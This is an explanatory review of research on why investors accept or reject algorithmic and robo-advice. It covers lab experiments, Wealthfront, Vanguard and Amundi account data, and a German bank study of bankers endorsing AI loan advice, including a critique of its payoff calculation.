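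Betrayal aversion is a strong dislike of having one's trust violated, separate from any dislike of losing money. Kormylo describes an earlier study by Koehler and Gershoff in which people chose between two car airbags. With the first, a driver in a serious crash had a 2% chance of dying. The second lowered that chance to 1% but added a 0.01% chance that the airbag itself would kill a driver who would otherwise have survived. Only about a third chose the second airbag, although it cut the total risk almost in half. People seem to find harm especially disturbing when it comes from something meant to protect them.

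An investor with the same feelings might value an adviser roughly like this:

$$\text{value} = \text{expected return} - \text{penalty for risk} - p \times b$$

Here *p* is the chance of betrayal and *b* is how bad betrayal would feel. An investor who cares only about money has a *b* of zero. To measure betrayal aversion, an experiment has to change *p* while keeping the financial terms the same.

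Kormylo recruited 275 people online to play an investment game with real earnings. In each of 40 rounds, they either chose how much to invest in a risky asset or let an adviser choose. Some had a human adviser, a business student who appeared on a video call, and others had an algorithm. The student submitted the algorithm's figures, so both advisers gave the same recommendations. Participants knew that people who used the adviser earned more on average.

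After ten rounds, some participants learned that the adviser would occasionally invest too much for self-interested reasons, while others learned that it would occasionally make an accidental error. If people worried only about losing money, both warnings should have discouraged them from using the adviser. The table shows how often each group used its adviser in the remaining 30 rounds.

| Warning | Human adviser | Algorithm |
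|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 40.6% |
| Accidental errors | 45.2% | 48.9% |
| Self-interested decisions | 29.1% | 46.2% |

Only the warning about a self-interested human made people use their adviser less. People with a human adviser and no warning earned $10.29 on average. Those who received the warning earned $2.15 (about 20%) less because they made worse decisions on their own, not because the adviser took the money. People with a self-interested algorithm had no such loss.

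The earnings gap in this experiment could plausibly be due to chance (*p* = 0.072). But Kormylo found a similar and statistically clearer loss of $2.13 in a second experiment with 123 students and a different human adviser. The students earned more overall, so their loss was only about 11%.

The design separates betrayal from error well, but not perfectly. The warnings did not give exact probabilities, so participants may have expected a selfish adviser to cause more damage than a careless one. They may also have found a self-interested algorithm hard to imagine, since software does not benefit from a commission. But the company that owns the software can, and clients might feel betrayed by that company if its robo-advisor steered them into its own expensive funds. Kormylo did not test whether naming a person or firm that profits from the algorithm would bring the reaction back.

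People who have had bad experiences with human advisers, or have read about adviser misconduct, might choose an algorithm to avoid feeling betrayed, even if it earned no more than a human would.

### Thinking an algorithm is worse and disliking it anyway

Someone may refuse an algorithm because they expect it to do worse, or because they dislike using one however well it does. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, puts both reasons into one equation, which in simplified form is:

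$$\text{preference for the human} = w(\mu_H - \mu_A) + (c_A - c_H)$$

The first part represents belief, with *μ* standing for how able the person thinks humans (*H*) or algorithms (*A*) are in general. The second represents dislike, with *c* standing for how unpleasant the person finds it to rely on each. The weight *w* is 1 when the person has no evidence about this particular human and algorithm, and falls towards 0 as the evidence improves.

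Suppose an investor expects a human manager to earn 6% a year and an algorithm 4%, and would give up half a percentage point of return to avoid using the algorithm. Before she sees any evidence, the human has a 2.5-point advantage. If she then sees equally good records for both, and gives them as much weight as her earlier beliefs, *w* is 0.5 and the advantage falls to 1.5 points. With perfect evidence that they perform equally well, it falls to 0.5 points. A company can therefore reduce false beliefs by publishing its results, but good results won't remove an investor's dislike of the algorithm.

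The distinction offers one explanation for the last two experiments by Niszczota and Kaszás. In the fourth, some participants may have disliked the algorithm but chosen it because they thought it would be more accurate. In the fifth, the researchers told participants that the humans and the algorithm were equally accurate, which would have removed that reason and let the dislike affect their choices. But the researchers also said that accuracy could differ for particular stocks or industries, so participants who thought human experience was useful for the stocks they were shown could still have expected the humans to be more accurate. The fifth experiment also paid no bonus for choosing the better forecaster.

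Antoniou tested the model with 349 people in the UK, who judged whether answers to five economics questions were correct and earned 50p for each correct judgment. Everyone saw the same answers, but one group read that they came from human economists, another read that they came from AI chatbots, and a third got no information about the source. The model predicts that beliefs about the source should matter more for questions that require judgment than for those with a clear mathematical answer.

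People rated economists' and chatbots' answers about equally for both types of question. They may have had no bias, but the experiment had only about a 52% chance of detecting a small to moderate one. Participants also rated answers rather than handing over money. People may worry about regretting a decision to delegate an investment, which could make them more reluctant to delegate. The equation is therefore more useful than the experiment's result for understanding investment decisions.

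Disliking a source of advice may not affect how people use the advice. Musso, a researcher at City, University of London, ran two investment studies with 716 participants and real rewards. Participants made similar use of AI and human advice, even if they preferred the human's. However, those with strong preferences made better use of information from the source they liked.

### How much return people will give up for control

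Schaap and Bosse tested what happens when the better investor offers the customer less control. They ran three experiments with about 210 people each, two on investing and one on dating. In the investment experiments, a human expert and an algorithm each offered an expected return of either 3% or 21%, and each either gave advice that the customer could reject or invested the money automatically. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

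When the investment was imaginary, the return mattered most. The average preference was 6.2 when the algorithm offered 21% and the expert 3%, and 1.8 when the offers were reversed. Letting customers reject the algorithm's advice had a much smaller effect, moving the average only from 3.5 to 4.0. When participants had £1 of real money to invest, the return still had a large effect, but the ability to reject the advice had no detectable effect.

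Investors may still care a lot about control despite these results, because the gap in returns was very large, at 18 percentage points. If preference rises steadily with the return, the results for the imaginary investment imply that control was worth about 4 to 6 percentage points of return a year, which is more than the difference in fees between most investment services. This estimate is rough because the experiments included no returns between 3% and 21%. In the real-money version, participants could lose at most £1, so they had little need for a veto.

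Control mattered more than accuracy in the dating experiment, where people also slightly preferred the human. Investors can easily compare returns, but a dating service's claim of 95% accuracy is less help to customers in predicting whether they will like the person they meet. Retirement planning may fall between the two, because savers want high returns but also have personal goals that returns don't measure.

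In the investment experiments, participants had no general preference for the human or the algorithm. Antoniou describes a similar finding by Germann and Merkle (2023), whose participants cared mainly about returns and had no strong preference for a human or an algorithm to manage the investment.

### Deciding for oneself and for other people

In portfolio experiments by Filiz and colleagues (2022), reported in *Algorithm Aversion as an obstacle in the establishment of robo advisors*, people used a robo-advisor about as often when they invested for someone else as when they invested for themselves. When they invested for others, they used it only about 40% of the time. People might have been more willing to use an algorithm when investing for a relative, because pride in one's own judgment seems a poor reason to risk another person's money, or less willing, because a loss would be harder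 to explain.

Other experiments produced similar figures when people could make the investment decisions themselves. In the Swedish experiment, 38% delegated to the algorithm, and Kormylo's participants used theirs in 41% of rounds when they had received no warning. In the artificial stock market at the University of Pisa, 37% kept their algorithm. The tasks differed too much to treat 40% as a general rule, but in each case participants made most of the decisions themselves. Kormylo's participants chose human advisers little more often than algorithms, and the Swedish clients chose them clearly less often. Much of the apparent rejection of algorithms in these experiments may therefore be a reluctance to let anyone else decide.

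### Which features change the result

Real money does not seem to be enough to remove a preference for humans. Schaap and Bosse found no general preference in their investment experiments, whether the money was imaginary or real. Niszczota and Kaszás found that the preference disappeared when they introduced a bonus, but they had also changed the question from who should be allowed to make a decision to who would predict prices better. That change may explain more than the bonus does.

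Information about performance can lead people to choose the algorithm if they had underestimated it, or the human if they had assumed the algorithm was better. A large known difference in returns seems to outweigh most people's feelings about whether a human or an algorithm is investing. In a 2015 study, however, many forecasters who had watched a model make mistakes still rejected it after seeing that it was more accurate, so a good record may be less persuasive when people see each error behind it.

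People tend to prefer the algorithm when there is a conflict of interest, at least if they don't connect the algorithm with a company that profits from its decisions. They probably prefer a human for moral choices, but the evidence for this is weaker. Aversion to algorithms was clearest when people judged whether one should be free to choose companies for their pension fund, and it was no weaker when the companies were uncontroversial. A service that lets customers choose what to exclude, and uses software only to apply those choices, might avoid much of this objection, but none of these experiments tested such a service.

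## Robo-advisors: who signs up, who stays and what they gain

Outside the laboratory, savers can ignore a robo-advisor, or join one and leave later, and most of what they own may be at stake. Records from real accounts show how they respond.

### How a robo-advisor manages money

In 2015 the American firm Wealthfront ran a purely automated service with no option of a human adviser. *Robo advisors and access to wealth management* (Reher and Sokolinski, 2024) describes how its basic product worked.

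1. The client filled in a questionnaire about their age, income, savings and background, and said what they would do in some hypothetical investment situations.
2. The software turned the answers into a risk score between 0.5 and 10, in steps of 0.5.
3. Each of the 20 possible scores led to one portfolio of ten exchange-traded funds, which are funds that people can buy and sell like shares. They covered American and foreign stocks, several kinds of bonds, property and commodities.
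4. The software bought the funds and rebalanced the portfolio when its mix drifted from the target.
5. Wealthfront charged 0.25% of the account a year, or nothing if the account held less than $10,000.

Clients could not pick the funds, and two clients with the same score got the same portfolio. Older and less wealthy clients generally got fewer stocks and more bonds.

Rebalancing can feel uncomfortable because it can mean buying more of an asset that has just lost money, when a nervous client might want to sell it. Suppose a client has $10,000, with a target of 60% stocks and 40% bonds, and stocks fall by 20% while bonds hold their value. The portfolio is now worth $8,800, and stocks make up $4,800 of it, or 54.5%. To get back to 60%, the software sells $480 of bonds and buys $480 of stocks.

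The fund company Vanguard offers hybrid advice through its Personal Advisor Services. An algorithm draws up a financial plan and puts the client on one of five "glide paths", which set the mix of investments over time. A human adviser explains the plan before the client accepts it and remains available afterwards, but the software manages the portfolio. The fee is 0.30% a year or less, on top of the cost of the funds.

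### What changed in clients' portfolios

Rossi and Utkus (2024), in *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, followed 55,202 people who had managed their own investments at Vanguard and joined its robo-advising service between 2015 and 2017. The median client was 65 and had about $408,000 invested. The table compares clients' average portfolios in the month before they joined and six months after.

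| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 56% | 59% |
| Bonds | 25% | 39% |
| Cash | 19% | 2% |
| Index funds, as a share of fund holdings | 46% | 81% |
| International funds, as a share of fund holdings | 11% | 31% |
| Yearly cost of the funds | 0.23% | 0.10% |

Clients' portfolios also became more alike. Before joining, the tenth of clients with the smallest share of their portfolio in stocks held 15% or less, and the tenth with the largest share held 92% or more. Six months later, those figures were 39% and 85%.

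To judge whether the new portfolios were better, Rossi and Utkus estimated each client's Sharpe ratio, which measures expected reward per unit of risk:

$$\text{Sharpe ratio} = \frac{\text{expected return} - \text{return on a risk-free asset}}{\text{volatility}}$$

The ratio rose by 16.1% on average. Expected returns fell slightly, but volatility fell by 15.8%, mainly because clients' portfolios were better diversified. For example, a portfolio that is expected to beat cash by 5% a year with a volatility of 12% has a ratio of 0.42. If the expected gain over cash falls to 4.9% and volatility falls to 10.1%, the ratio rises to about 0.49, even though the client should expect to earn slightly less.

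The average client's total costs rose from about 0.23% to about 0.40% a year, because the funds became 0.13 percentage points cheaper but the advisory fee added up to 0.30 points. The median client paid roughly $690 more a year. Clients also spent about six fewer hours a year on their investments, which Rossi and Utkus value at $450. On these figures, the time saved would not cover the extra cost by itself, so clients would benefit overall only if lower risk, financial planning or peace of mind were worth the difference.

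The gains varied widely and were largest for people who had held few stocks, few index funds and few foreign investments. These people were also more likely to join and less likely to quit, which suggests that many clients could judge fairly well whether they needed help.

Clients chose to sign up, which also limits what the study can show. Someone who joins a robo-advisor may have just decided to put their finances in order, and might have moved out of cash anyway. Some clients built up cash in the months before joining, so their earlier portfolios look worse than usual. The sample excludes anyone who quit within six months. Rossi and Utkus call their results descriptive rather than causal, but note that clients did not know the algorithm in advance and so can't have designed the new portfolios themselves.

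An older study of a very different tool also found that the benefit depended on the client's starting position. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) examined software that an Indian brokerage offered to people who owned individual shares. The software recommended a new mix of shares, and clients had to place every trade themselves. It helped clients with poorly diversified portfolios by leading them to hold more stocks, but clients who were already diversified saw no such benefit. Good advice on diversification is worth little to them, so they may not be making a mistake if they turn down a robo-advisor.

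### Who joined when the minimum fell

Account minimums can also keep people from using robo-advisors. On 7 July 2015, Wealthfront unexpectedly cut its minimum from $5,000 to $500. Reher and Sokolinski used its deposit records from December 2014 to February 2016 to see who joined after the cut.

Reher and Sokolinski sorted clients by where their savings and investments placed them among American households. The middle group, from the second and third fifths, had between $1,000 and $42,000. This group's share of new clients was 16 percentage points higher than its share of existing clients, or roughly double. To rule out a general rise in the popularity of robo-advisors, they compared this group with wealthier people, who could already afford the old minimum and to whom the cut should have mattered little. The number of wealthier clients did not rise in the same way. They estimate that lowering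 the minimum increased the number of middle-group clients by 108% and the total number of clients by 13%.

Before the cut, more than half of the middle-group clients opened their accounts with exactly $5,000, which suggests that many would have preferred to start with less. This bunching disappeared after the cut. New clients also seem to have been serious about investing. 71% made further deposits, and 98% kept their accounts open to the end of the data, although that was less than eight months later.

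These people joined as soon as they could afford to, but a survey of robo-advisor use in June 2015 would have counted them as non-users, and a reader might have attributed that to distrust. Reher and Sokolinski could also reproduce the increase in a model where people care only about the returns and risks of their investments, not about trust or reassurance. This doesn't prove that such feelings were absent, and the people in the data were already interested in automated investing. Still, low use is poor evidence of aversion when the service has a high entry price.

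The poorest fifth of households, who had less than $1,000 saved, did not join in greater numbers. Even $500 was more than half of their savings.

In the same model, new clients gain an average of 0.8% of lifetime consumption. The gain is 1.7% for people over 55 and 0.6% for those under 35, because many of the younger clients would soon have saved $5,000 anyway. About 70% of the gain disappears if the robo portfolio is no better diversified than the one the client would have built alone. These figures are model estimates rather than measured outcomes, and they assume that clients would otherwise manage their own investments.

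### A robo-advisor that asks first

Both American services trade without asking the client each time. Amundi, a large French asset manager, introduced a robo-advisor that asks first, in the savings plans that employers offer their staff. The software proposes a portfolio and makes the change if the employee accepts. When the portfolio later drifts too far from the target, the software emails the employee, who can approve a rebalancing or ignore the alert. In *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, Bianchi and Brière (2026) studied how employees used it, with records from Amundi, where Brière works.

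Most employees never started signing up. By November 2018, about 15 months after the launch, 646,884 people had access to the service. About 190,000 of them started to sign up, and 14,635 finished, or 2.3% of those with access. In the experiments on delegating investments, around 40% of participants used the algorithm. The difference is weak evidence of how much each group trusted software, because participants in the experiments had to decide, while employees could leave the email unread and had to pay for the service.

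Bianchi and Brière compared subscribers with people who started to sign up but then declined. This comparison is fairer than one with all non-users because both groups had shown some interest. However, whatever made some people decline could still affect the results.

French subscribers logged in 0.28 more times a month, compared with an average of one. Vanguard clients had spent less time on their investments after joining. The difference makes sense because the Vanguard clients had handed over the trading, while the French clients still had to approve it. French clients who received an alert moved about 4 percentage points closer to their target share of stocks than people who had declined the service and whose portfolios had drifted just as far. The alerts closed most of the gap, which averaged 6.2 points at the time of an alert.

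Subscribers' returns rose by about 2.6 percentage points a year relative to the comparison group, after fund fees. Part of this came from holding more stocks, and about half came from how they rebalanced over time. The result covers only a few years, up to June 2021, and taking more risk to earn higher returns can also lead to larger losses.

The French savers would have earned only 0.025 percentage points a year more if the software had rebalanced automatically instead of letting them refuse its proposals. In the artificial stock market at the University of Pisa, overriding the algorithm moved people away from the best strategy, but those participants made several decisions a day. The French savers got an alert in fewer than one month in ten and chose among broad funds, so a refusal did less damage. TSE Reflect's *Do robots make us better investors?* (2025) concludes from this research that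 the "sweet spot" combines the algorithm with human oversight. The returns support only the weaker claim that client control cost savers little. Control may still be worth having if it makes people more willing to join or teaches them about investing, but the study did not measure either.

### Why clients leave, and what a human adviser changes

Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2025) studied what keeps people with an algorithm once they have joined. In *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation*, they modelled the decision to leave Vanguard's hybrid service and tested the model on the service's records from 2014 to 2018. An earlier version of the paper circulated in 2023 as *Algorithm Aversion: Theory and Evidence from Robo-Advice*.

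In the model, a client reconsiders every month and stays as long as

$$m + u + \text{value of keeping the option to stay} > 0$$

Here *m* is how much more the client expects to earn each month with the service than without it. The second term, *u*, covers everything about being a client other than returns. It is negative if dealing with an algorithm is unpleasant, and positive if the client enjoys being looked after or values help with taxes. The third term accounts for the chance to find out whether the service is good, which people give up when they leave.

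Clients cannot see how good the algorithm is, so they learn from their returns. If a client starts out as confident as someone who has already watched *n* months of results, then after the first month with a return of *r*, relative to investing alone, the new expectation is

$$m_{\text{new}} = m_{\text{old}} + \frac{r - m_{\text{old}}}{n + 1}$$

A client may therefore leave for any of three reasons: they dislike the service (low *u*), they expected little from it to begin with (low *m*), or they were so unsure that a few bad months changed their mind (low *n*). As in Antoniou's equation, a good record can remedy only the second and third reasons, because they rest on beliefs. Uncertainty also gives clients some reason to stay, since those who are unsure have more to learn by waiting.

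Vanguard gave every client a human adviser, so Greig and colleagues could not run the ideal test of comparing clients who had an adviser with clients who had none. Instead, they compared advisers who were good at keeping clients with those who were less so. Vanguard matched clients with advisers by who was free for the first call, which was close to random. The researchers rated each client's adviser by the share of the adviser's other clients who stayed, so that a client's own departure could not affect the rating, and then split the advisers at the median. Clients of the two groups held similar portfolios and earned similar returns, so any difference in departures had to come from something other than investment skill.

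After three years, 90.6% of clients with a high-retention adviser were still with the service, compared with 86.8% of other clients, and the gap widened after losses.

| Share of clients leaving each month | Average return since joining positive | Average return since joining negative |
|---|---|---|
| High-retention adviser | 0.33% | 0.43% |
| Low-retention adviser | 0.44% | 0.62% |

High-retention advisers spent 133 minutes a year with each client, compared with 115 for the others. The extra time came from meetings the adviser arranged, mostly when markets were calm. In bad markets, low-retention advisers had more contact with their clients than usual, but many of those clients left anyway. Explaining the service before a loss seems to help more than explaining it afterward. However, the advisers were assigned almost at random and the meetings were not, so the better advisers may just have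 been more convincing, and 18 more minutes with a poor one might change little.

Nearly everyone who left gave a reason. The most common was wanting to manage their own money (29%), and another 6% disagreed with the investment approach. Clients of low-retention advisers gave these two reasons more often, while clients of high-retention advisers more often cited cost and performance. The desire for control found in the forecasting and investment experiments therefore also appears among clients who actually left.

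By the model's estimates, a high-retention adviser made a new client as confident as someone who had seen about 20 years of returns. For a low-retention adviser, the figure was about 12 years. If both clients expect the service to beat their own investing by 0.21% a month, the average gap in the data, and it then does 5% worse than their own investing in one month, the first client's expectation falls to about 0.19% and the second's to about 0.17%, so neither has much reason to panic.

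Confidence accounted for the smaller part of an adviser's value. Greig and colleagues estimate that moving from a low-retention to a high-retention adviser was worth as much to a client as a one-off payment of 9.6% of their initial wealth. About nine-tenths of this value came from *u*, the part unrelated to returns. The change of adviser was equivalent to adding 0.3% a year to the portfolio, roughly the fee for the whole service.

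The evidence doesn't settle whether this is the value of relieving people's dislike of algorithms, though the 2023 title encouraged that reading. The estimate of *u* was positive even for clients of low-retention advisers, so on balance these people liked being in the service. They may have valued the adviser's company, or the tax help, just as much if a human had also picked the investments. Greig and colleagues acknowledge that the effects may not be unique to robo-advice. Everyone in the data had already agreed to let software manage their money, so the people with the strongest objections were probably not included.

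### What clients did when markets fell

A market fall is the closest real-account equivalent of the practice rounds in the 2015 forecasting studies, but far fewer people rejected the algorithm after a fall than after those rounds. The highest exit rate in the table above was 0.62% of clients a month, or about 7% over a year.

Several differences could explain this. Clients had to make an effort to leave, while the forecasters had to make a fresh choice. The clients had also chosen the service themselves and had someone to call. Perhaps most importantly, a portfolio of index funds falls when the market falls, so clients can blame the market rather than the software.

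Clients can also keep a service but ignore its recommendations. The French savers could easily do so, and Bianchi and Brière found that they were significantly less likely to follow the software's recommendations in the falling markets of October to December 2018 and February to March 2020. For savers whose share of stocks had dropped below target, following the recommendation in the second period meant buying stocks during the first weeks of the pandemic. Reluctance was understandable, but world stock markets recovered their losses within months.

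Savers who declined the service seem to have done even worse. When they rebalanced, they tended to move away from their target, as happens when investors buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, whereas subscribers moved towards theirs. This comparison covers all periods in which portfolios had drifted, not just the 2020 crash.

Neither study includes clients with a purely human adviser, so neither shows whether people are more likely to stay when a person also picks the investments. The Vanguard records end in 2018, before the pandemic, and the French ones in June 2021. They therefore can't show how clients reacted in 2022, when bonds fell along with stocks and cautious portfolios lost far more than many of their owners expected, or in April 2025, when new American tariffs caused a sharp but brief market fall. The year 2022 would be the harder test, because a client with a low risk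 score who loses money on bonds may well conclude that the score was wrong and blame the system as well as the market.

### What the fee costs over thirty years

Most of the gains from robo-advice come from diversification and from sticking to a plan, and an ordinary human adviser could provide both. The main argument for software is that it costs less. Suppose two clients each invest 100,000 for 30 years and earn 5% a year before fees. One pays 0.25% a year and the other 1%. Their final balances are

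$$100{,}000 \times (1 + 0.05 - 0.0025)^{30} \approx 402{,}000$$

$$100{,}000 \times (1 + 0.05 - 0.01)^{30} \approx 324{,}000$$

In the first year the fees differ by about 750, but by the end the second client has 78,000 less, because money paid in fees can no longer grow. These fees are illustrative, and the example assumes that both services earn the same return before fees. An adviser who raised the client's return by 0.75 percentage points a year would make up the difference. Even an adviser with no talent for picking investments could do this, for example by stopping the client from selling everything in a crash and missing the recovery.

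The example also shows the benefit of hybrid advice. If software can manage the portfolio at low cost, the client needs to pay a human only for the remaining work, such as planning and reassurance.

### Why firms added advisers and closed automated services

Robo-advice grew quickly, but much of the money went to large firms that already had customers. The five largest American services managed $30.4 billion in 2015 and $283 billion in 2020, according to Reher and Sokolinski. Vanguard and the broker Charles Schwab overtook the start-ups soon after launching their robo-advisors in 2015, partly by moving in money from their existing services. Rossi and Utkus report that by February 2019 Vanguard's hybrid service held $115 billion, compared with $16 billion at Betterment and $11 billion at Wealthfront.

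Banks and brokers then competed for smaller accounts. InvestmentNews' *Merrill drops robo-advice minimum to $1,000* reports that Fidelity stopped charging fees on accounts under $10,000 and Goldman Sachs launched its Marcus Invest service with a $1,000 minimum. But in 2024 Goldman Sachs agreed to transfer Marcus Invest's accounts to Betterment, and JPMorgan closed its own automated investing service.

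One explanation is that too few people wanted software to manage their money. Brookings describes access to human advisers as a way to attract people who do not trust algorithms enough to rely on automation alone. Advisorpedia's *Getting Financial Advice in the Age of AI* reports a survey in which 52% of Americans preferred to talk to a human about financial advice and 10% would choose an AI tool alone. The French take-up of 2.3% is also consistent with this explanation, but inertia could explain it equally well.

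The other explanation is that small accounts bring in too little money. An annual fee of 0.25% on $10,000 is $25. If a firm spent $300 on advertising and sign-up offers to win that client, it would need 12 years of fees to recover it, before paying for anything else. With a $1,000 account, it would need 120 years. Start-ups can hope that young clients will grow richer, but a large bank may have better uses for the money.

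Hybrid advice does not solve this problem, because human time costs more than software. If a client uses two hours of an adviser's time a year, at a cost to the firm of $200, a fee of 0.30% covers this only once the account reaches about $67,000. Greig and colleagues estimate that the extra retention from a high-retention adviser is worth about 0.26% of the client's assets to the firm, counting all future fees. That is roughly $1,250 for the median client in their data, who had about $479,000, and $13 for a client with $5,000. Firms therefore have a strong reason to give advisers to wealthy clients even if those clients do not particularly object to algorithms.

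Cost seems to explain the closures better than a general refusal to use software, since many people with modest savings joined Wealthfront and stayed after it lowered its minimum. Betterment's willingness to take over Goldman's clients also suggests that the accounts were worth more to a specialist, which could spread its costs over many accounts, than to a bank with a small robo-advice business. Wealthfront survived and reported about $88 billion in assets and 1.3 million clients in mid-2025, although much of that money was in cash accounts rather than managed portfolios.

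Reluctance probably matters more for the shift to hybrid advice. It also raises costs, because hesitant customers take more advertising and explanation to win over. The people most likely to benefit from diversification often have too little money to pay for a human who could persuade them to accept it. Firms that want to reach them need a cheaper way to involve a human than two hours of meetings a year. One option could be to have a banker sign off on advice prepared by AI.

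## A German savings bank puts a banker's name on AI advice

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested how a banker's sign-off changes AI advice and how customers respond to it. They worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans.

### What the bankers added

Someone who invests in a personal loan earns interest if the borrower repays and loses money if the borrower defaults. The researchers trained a neural network to predict defaults, using records of about 1.06 million past loans from an online lending platform. It used seven facts about each loan, including the interest rate and the borrower's income and occupation. In a test on other loans from the platform, 73% of its predictions were correct. For each loan, it produced a risk rating from 1 to 7 and a recommendation to invest or not.

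In September 2021, 27 bankers from two branches each assessed ten loans, drawn at random from a set of 24. For each loan, they gave a rating and a recommendation, saw the AI's rating, and then answered again. The researchers did not show them the AI's recommendation, so they would have to think about the rating rather than copy the answer. The bankers could earn €10 for a correct recommendation. Each banker took about ten minutes, or roughly 30 seconds per answer.

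The bankers' final recommendations matched the AI's 70% of the time, up about 12 percentage points from before they saw its rating. Their changes did not make the advice more accurate, and their final recommendations were right 3 points less often than the AI's. With only 27 bankers, that difference could be due to chance, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 2.

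The bankers had little to add, because they saw the same seven facts as the AI and were advising a typical customer rather than a particular one. A banker who knew that a client was about to lose her job might have improved the advice.

### How customers responded

That autumn, research assistants recruited 137 customers who were visiting the two branches. Each customer looked at the same ten loans and decided, for each one, whether to invest €100 or keep it. The researchers supplied the money and promised that at least one participant in ten would receive the actual result of one of their decisions. Customers then received advice on every loan and decided again. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three descriptions of where the advice came from:

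- an AI
- a banker who had worked with an AI and had the final say
- a banker, with no mention of AI.

Both banker groups received the same advice, which was the most common final answer among the bankers who had assessed each loan. The researchers analysed the decisions of 130 customers, after excluding seven who had given the same answers throughout.

The AI and the bankers gave identical ratings and recommendations on four of the ten loans. These loans offer the simplest comparison, because only the description of the source differed. The table shows how often customers' decisions on them matched the advice.

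| Source of the advice | Before seeing it | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 68.9% | 68.3% |
| Banker working with AI | 65.5% | 79.2% |

The AI's advice made almost no overall difference to customers' decisions, although some customers may have moved towards it and others away. When customers believed a banker had approved it, the same advice brought their decisions about 14 points closer to the recommendations.

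Yang and colleagues also estimated the effect over all ten loans, adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers. By this estimate, customers were 15.5 points more likely to follow advice from a banker working with AI than from AI alone. The difference was 21.3 points for riskier loans and 9.4 for safer ones, and only the result for riskier loans was statistically clear.

Mentioning the AI did not make the banker's advice more persuasive. Customers who thought the banker had worked alone followed the advice slightly more often, by 5.4 points, but the difference could be due to chance.

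### Reassurance or a belief in better advice

A banker's involvement could persuade customers because they expect more accurate advice, or because they feel more comfortable relying on a person. Yang and colleagues favour the second explanation. Customers did not follow a banker and an AI together more than a banker alone, as they should have if they believed the two made a better team. The researchers also argue that people look for reassurance when they are uncertain, which would explain why the effect was larger for riskier loans.

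Another possible explanation for these results is that customers think bankers give better advice than AI, whether or not they use it. To test this, the researchers ran an online experiment in 2024 with 100 German speakers and analysed the data from 87 of them. Before learning who their adviser was, participants estimated how often each kind would be right. On average, they expected 76% for a banker with AI, 69% for an AI and 65% for a banker alone.

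If the bank's customers had similar expectations, a belief that a lone banker is more accurate can't explain why they followed one more than the AI. But the participants expected a banker with AI to be the most accurate. To account for this, the researchers told everyone that their adviser was right about 70% of the time, and gave both groups identical advice. People still followed the banker with AI more often, by 7.1 points after adjustments. Controlling for their earlier expectations made little difference.

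Participants also rated how comfortable and content they felt relying on the adviser, which the researchers call emotional trust. Among people who were unsure of their own decisions, emotional trust was higher when a banker was involved, and people with higher emotional trust followed the advice more. The researchers found no similar pattern for trust in the adviser's competence.

The evidence that comfort explains the banker's effect is weaker than the evidence that a belief in better accuracy does not. Controlling for emotional trust reduced the banker's overall effect only from 7.1 to 5.9 points, or by about a sixth. Participants rated their emotional trust after making their decisions, so some may have felt comfortable with the adviser because they had already followed the advice. The researchers also tested five explanations on 87 people, which made it more likely that one would appear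 to work by chance.

### Weaknesses in the bank experiment

The main comparison involved only 87 customers, 45 with AI advice and 42 with advice from a banker working with AI. The 15.5-point estimate is therefore uncertain, with a plausible range of about 6 to 25 points.

The descriptions also differed in more than the source of the advice. Both banker groups, but not the AI group, read that the banker's commission was no reason to mislead them. Customers with a banker and an AI also read that the banker could use the AI to make a more accurate assessment. Some of the effect may therefore come from these statements. In Kormylo's investment game, people used a human adviser much less after a warning about self-interest, so an assurance of honesty could plausibly make people use one more.

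The online experiment used more similar descriptions and produced an effect about half as large. This 7-point effect may be a better estimate of the effect of a banker's involvement alone, although the participants were younger and had no relationship with the bank. The difference between the two experiments' results could also be due to chance.

On six of the ten loans, the AI group and the group with a banker and an AI saw different ratings or recommendations, so the researchers can't separate the effect of the source from the effect of the advice. Their adjustments remove this problem, but the estimate of the source's effect across all ten loans then comes only from the four with identical advice.

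On two of those four loans, the advice was to invest, and the borrowers repaid. On the two riskier loans, the advice was not to invest, and the borrowers defaulted. The larger effect for riskier loans may therefore mean that people take a warning more seriously when it comes from a banker, whether or not they feel uncertain.

### Did customers earn 45% more?

Yang and colleagues report that customers advised by a banker and an AI had payoffs about 45% higher than those advised by AI alone. Customers who kept the €100 had a payoff of €100. Those who invested it lost everything if the borrower defaulted. If the borrower repaid, the investment grew at the loan's interest rate for its full term.

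The researchers compared the natural logarithms of these payoffs because a few large payoffs can distort an average. They first added 1 to every payoff, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, show that results from this method can't be read as percentages when a treatment changes how many people end up with zero. A true percentage would be the same whether payoffs were measured in euros or cents, but these results depend on the unit.

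To see why, suppose a banker's involvement saves 8 of every 100 decisions from ending with nothing, so that they end with €100 instead. This is roughly what the reported result implies. Measuring the payoffs in euros gives

$$0.08 \times \ln(100 + 1) \approx 0.369, \qquad e^{0.369} - 1 \approx 45\%$$

Measuring the same payoffs in cents gives

$$0.08 \times \ln(10{,}000 + 1) \approx 0.737, \qquad e^{0.737} - 1 \approx 109\%$$

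The actual gain in both cases is €8 per decision, or about 7% of the average final payoff of €111. When readers want a percentage, Chen and Roth recommend reporting the average gain as a share of the average payoff.

Even 7% is probably too high for the full set of loans, because the comparison again depends on the four loans with identical advice. The advice was right on all four, so following it always paid. Over all ten loans, the AI and the bankers were each right seven times. Readers can use the list of loans to calculate what simple strategies would have earned.

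| Strategy | Average payoff per loan |
|---|---|
| Keep the €100 every time | €100.0 |
| Follow the AI every time | €107.5 |
| Follow the bankers every time | €111.2 |
| Invest in every loan | €111.6 |
| Customers' actual decisions before advice | €115.2 |
| Customers' actual decisions after advice | €110.8 |

The last two rows cover all three groups. On average, customers did better before they received any advice. Being right on seven of the ten loans was no better than investing in all of them, since seven of the ten borrowers repaid. Both the AI and the bankers also mistakenly advised against a five-year loan at 18.25% interest, which would have turned €100 into €231.

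If the banker's involvement had made customers 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the bankers' advice on every loan, they would have gained only about €1.70 per loan, or 1.5%. With the 7.1-point effect from the online experiment, they would have gained about €0.80.

The advice did make results less variable, and a cautious saver might accept a lower average payoff for fewer total losses. Ten loans are also too few to show whether the AI or the bankers would give good advice in the long run. But the experiment gives little evidence that adding a banker made customers much better off.

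### More acceptance with less accuracy

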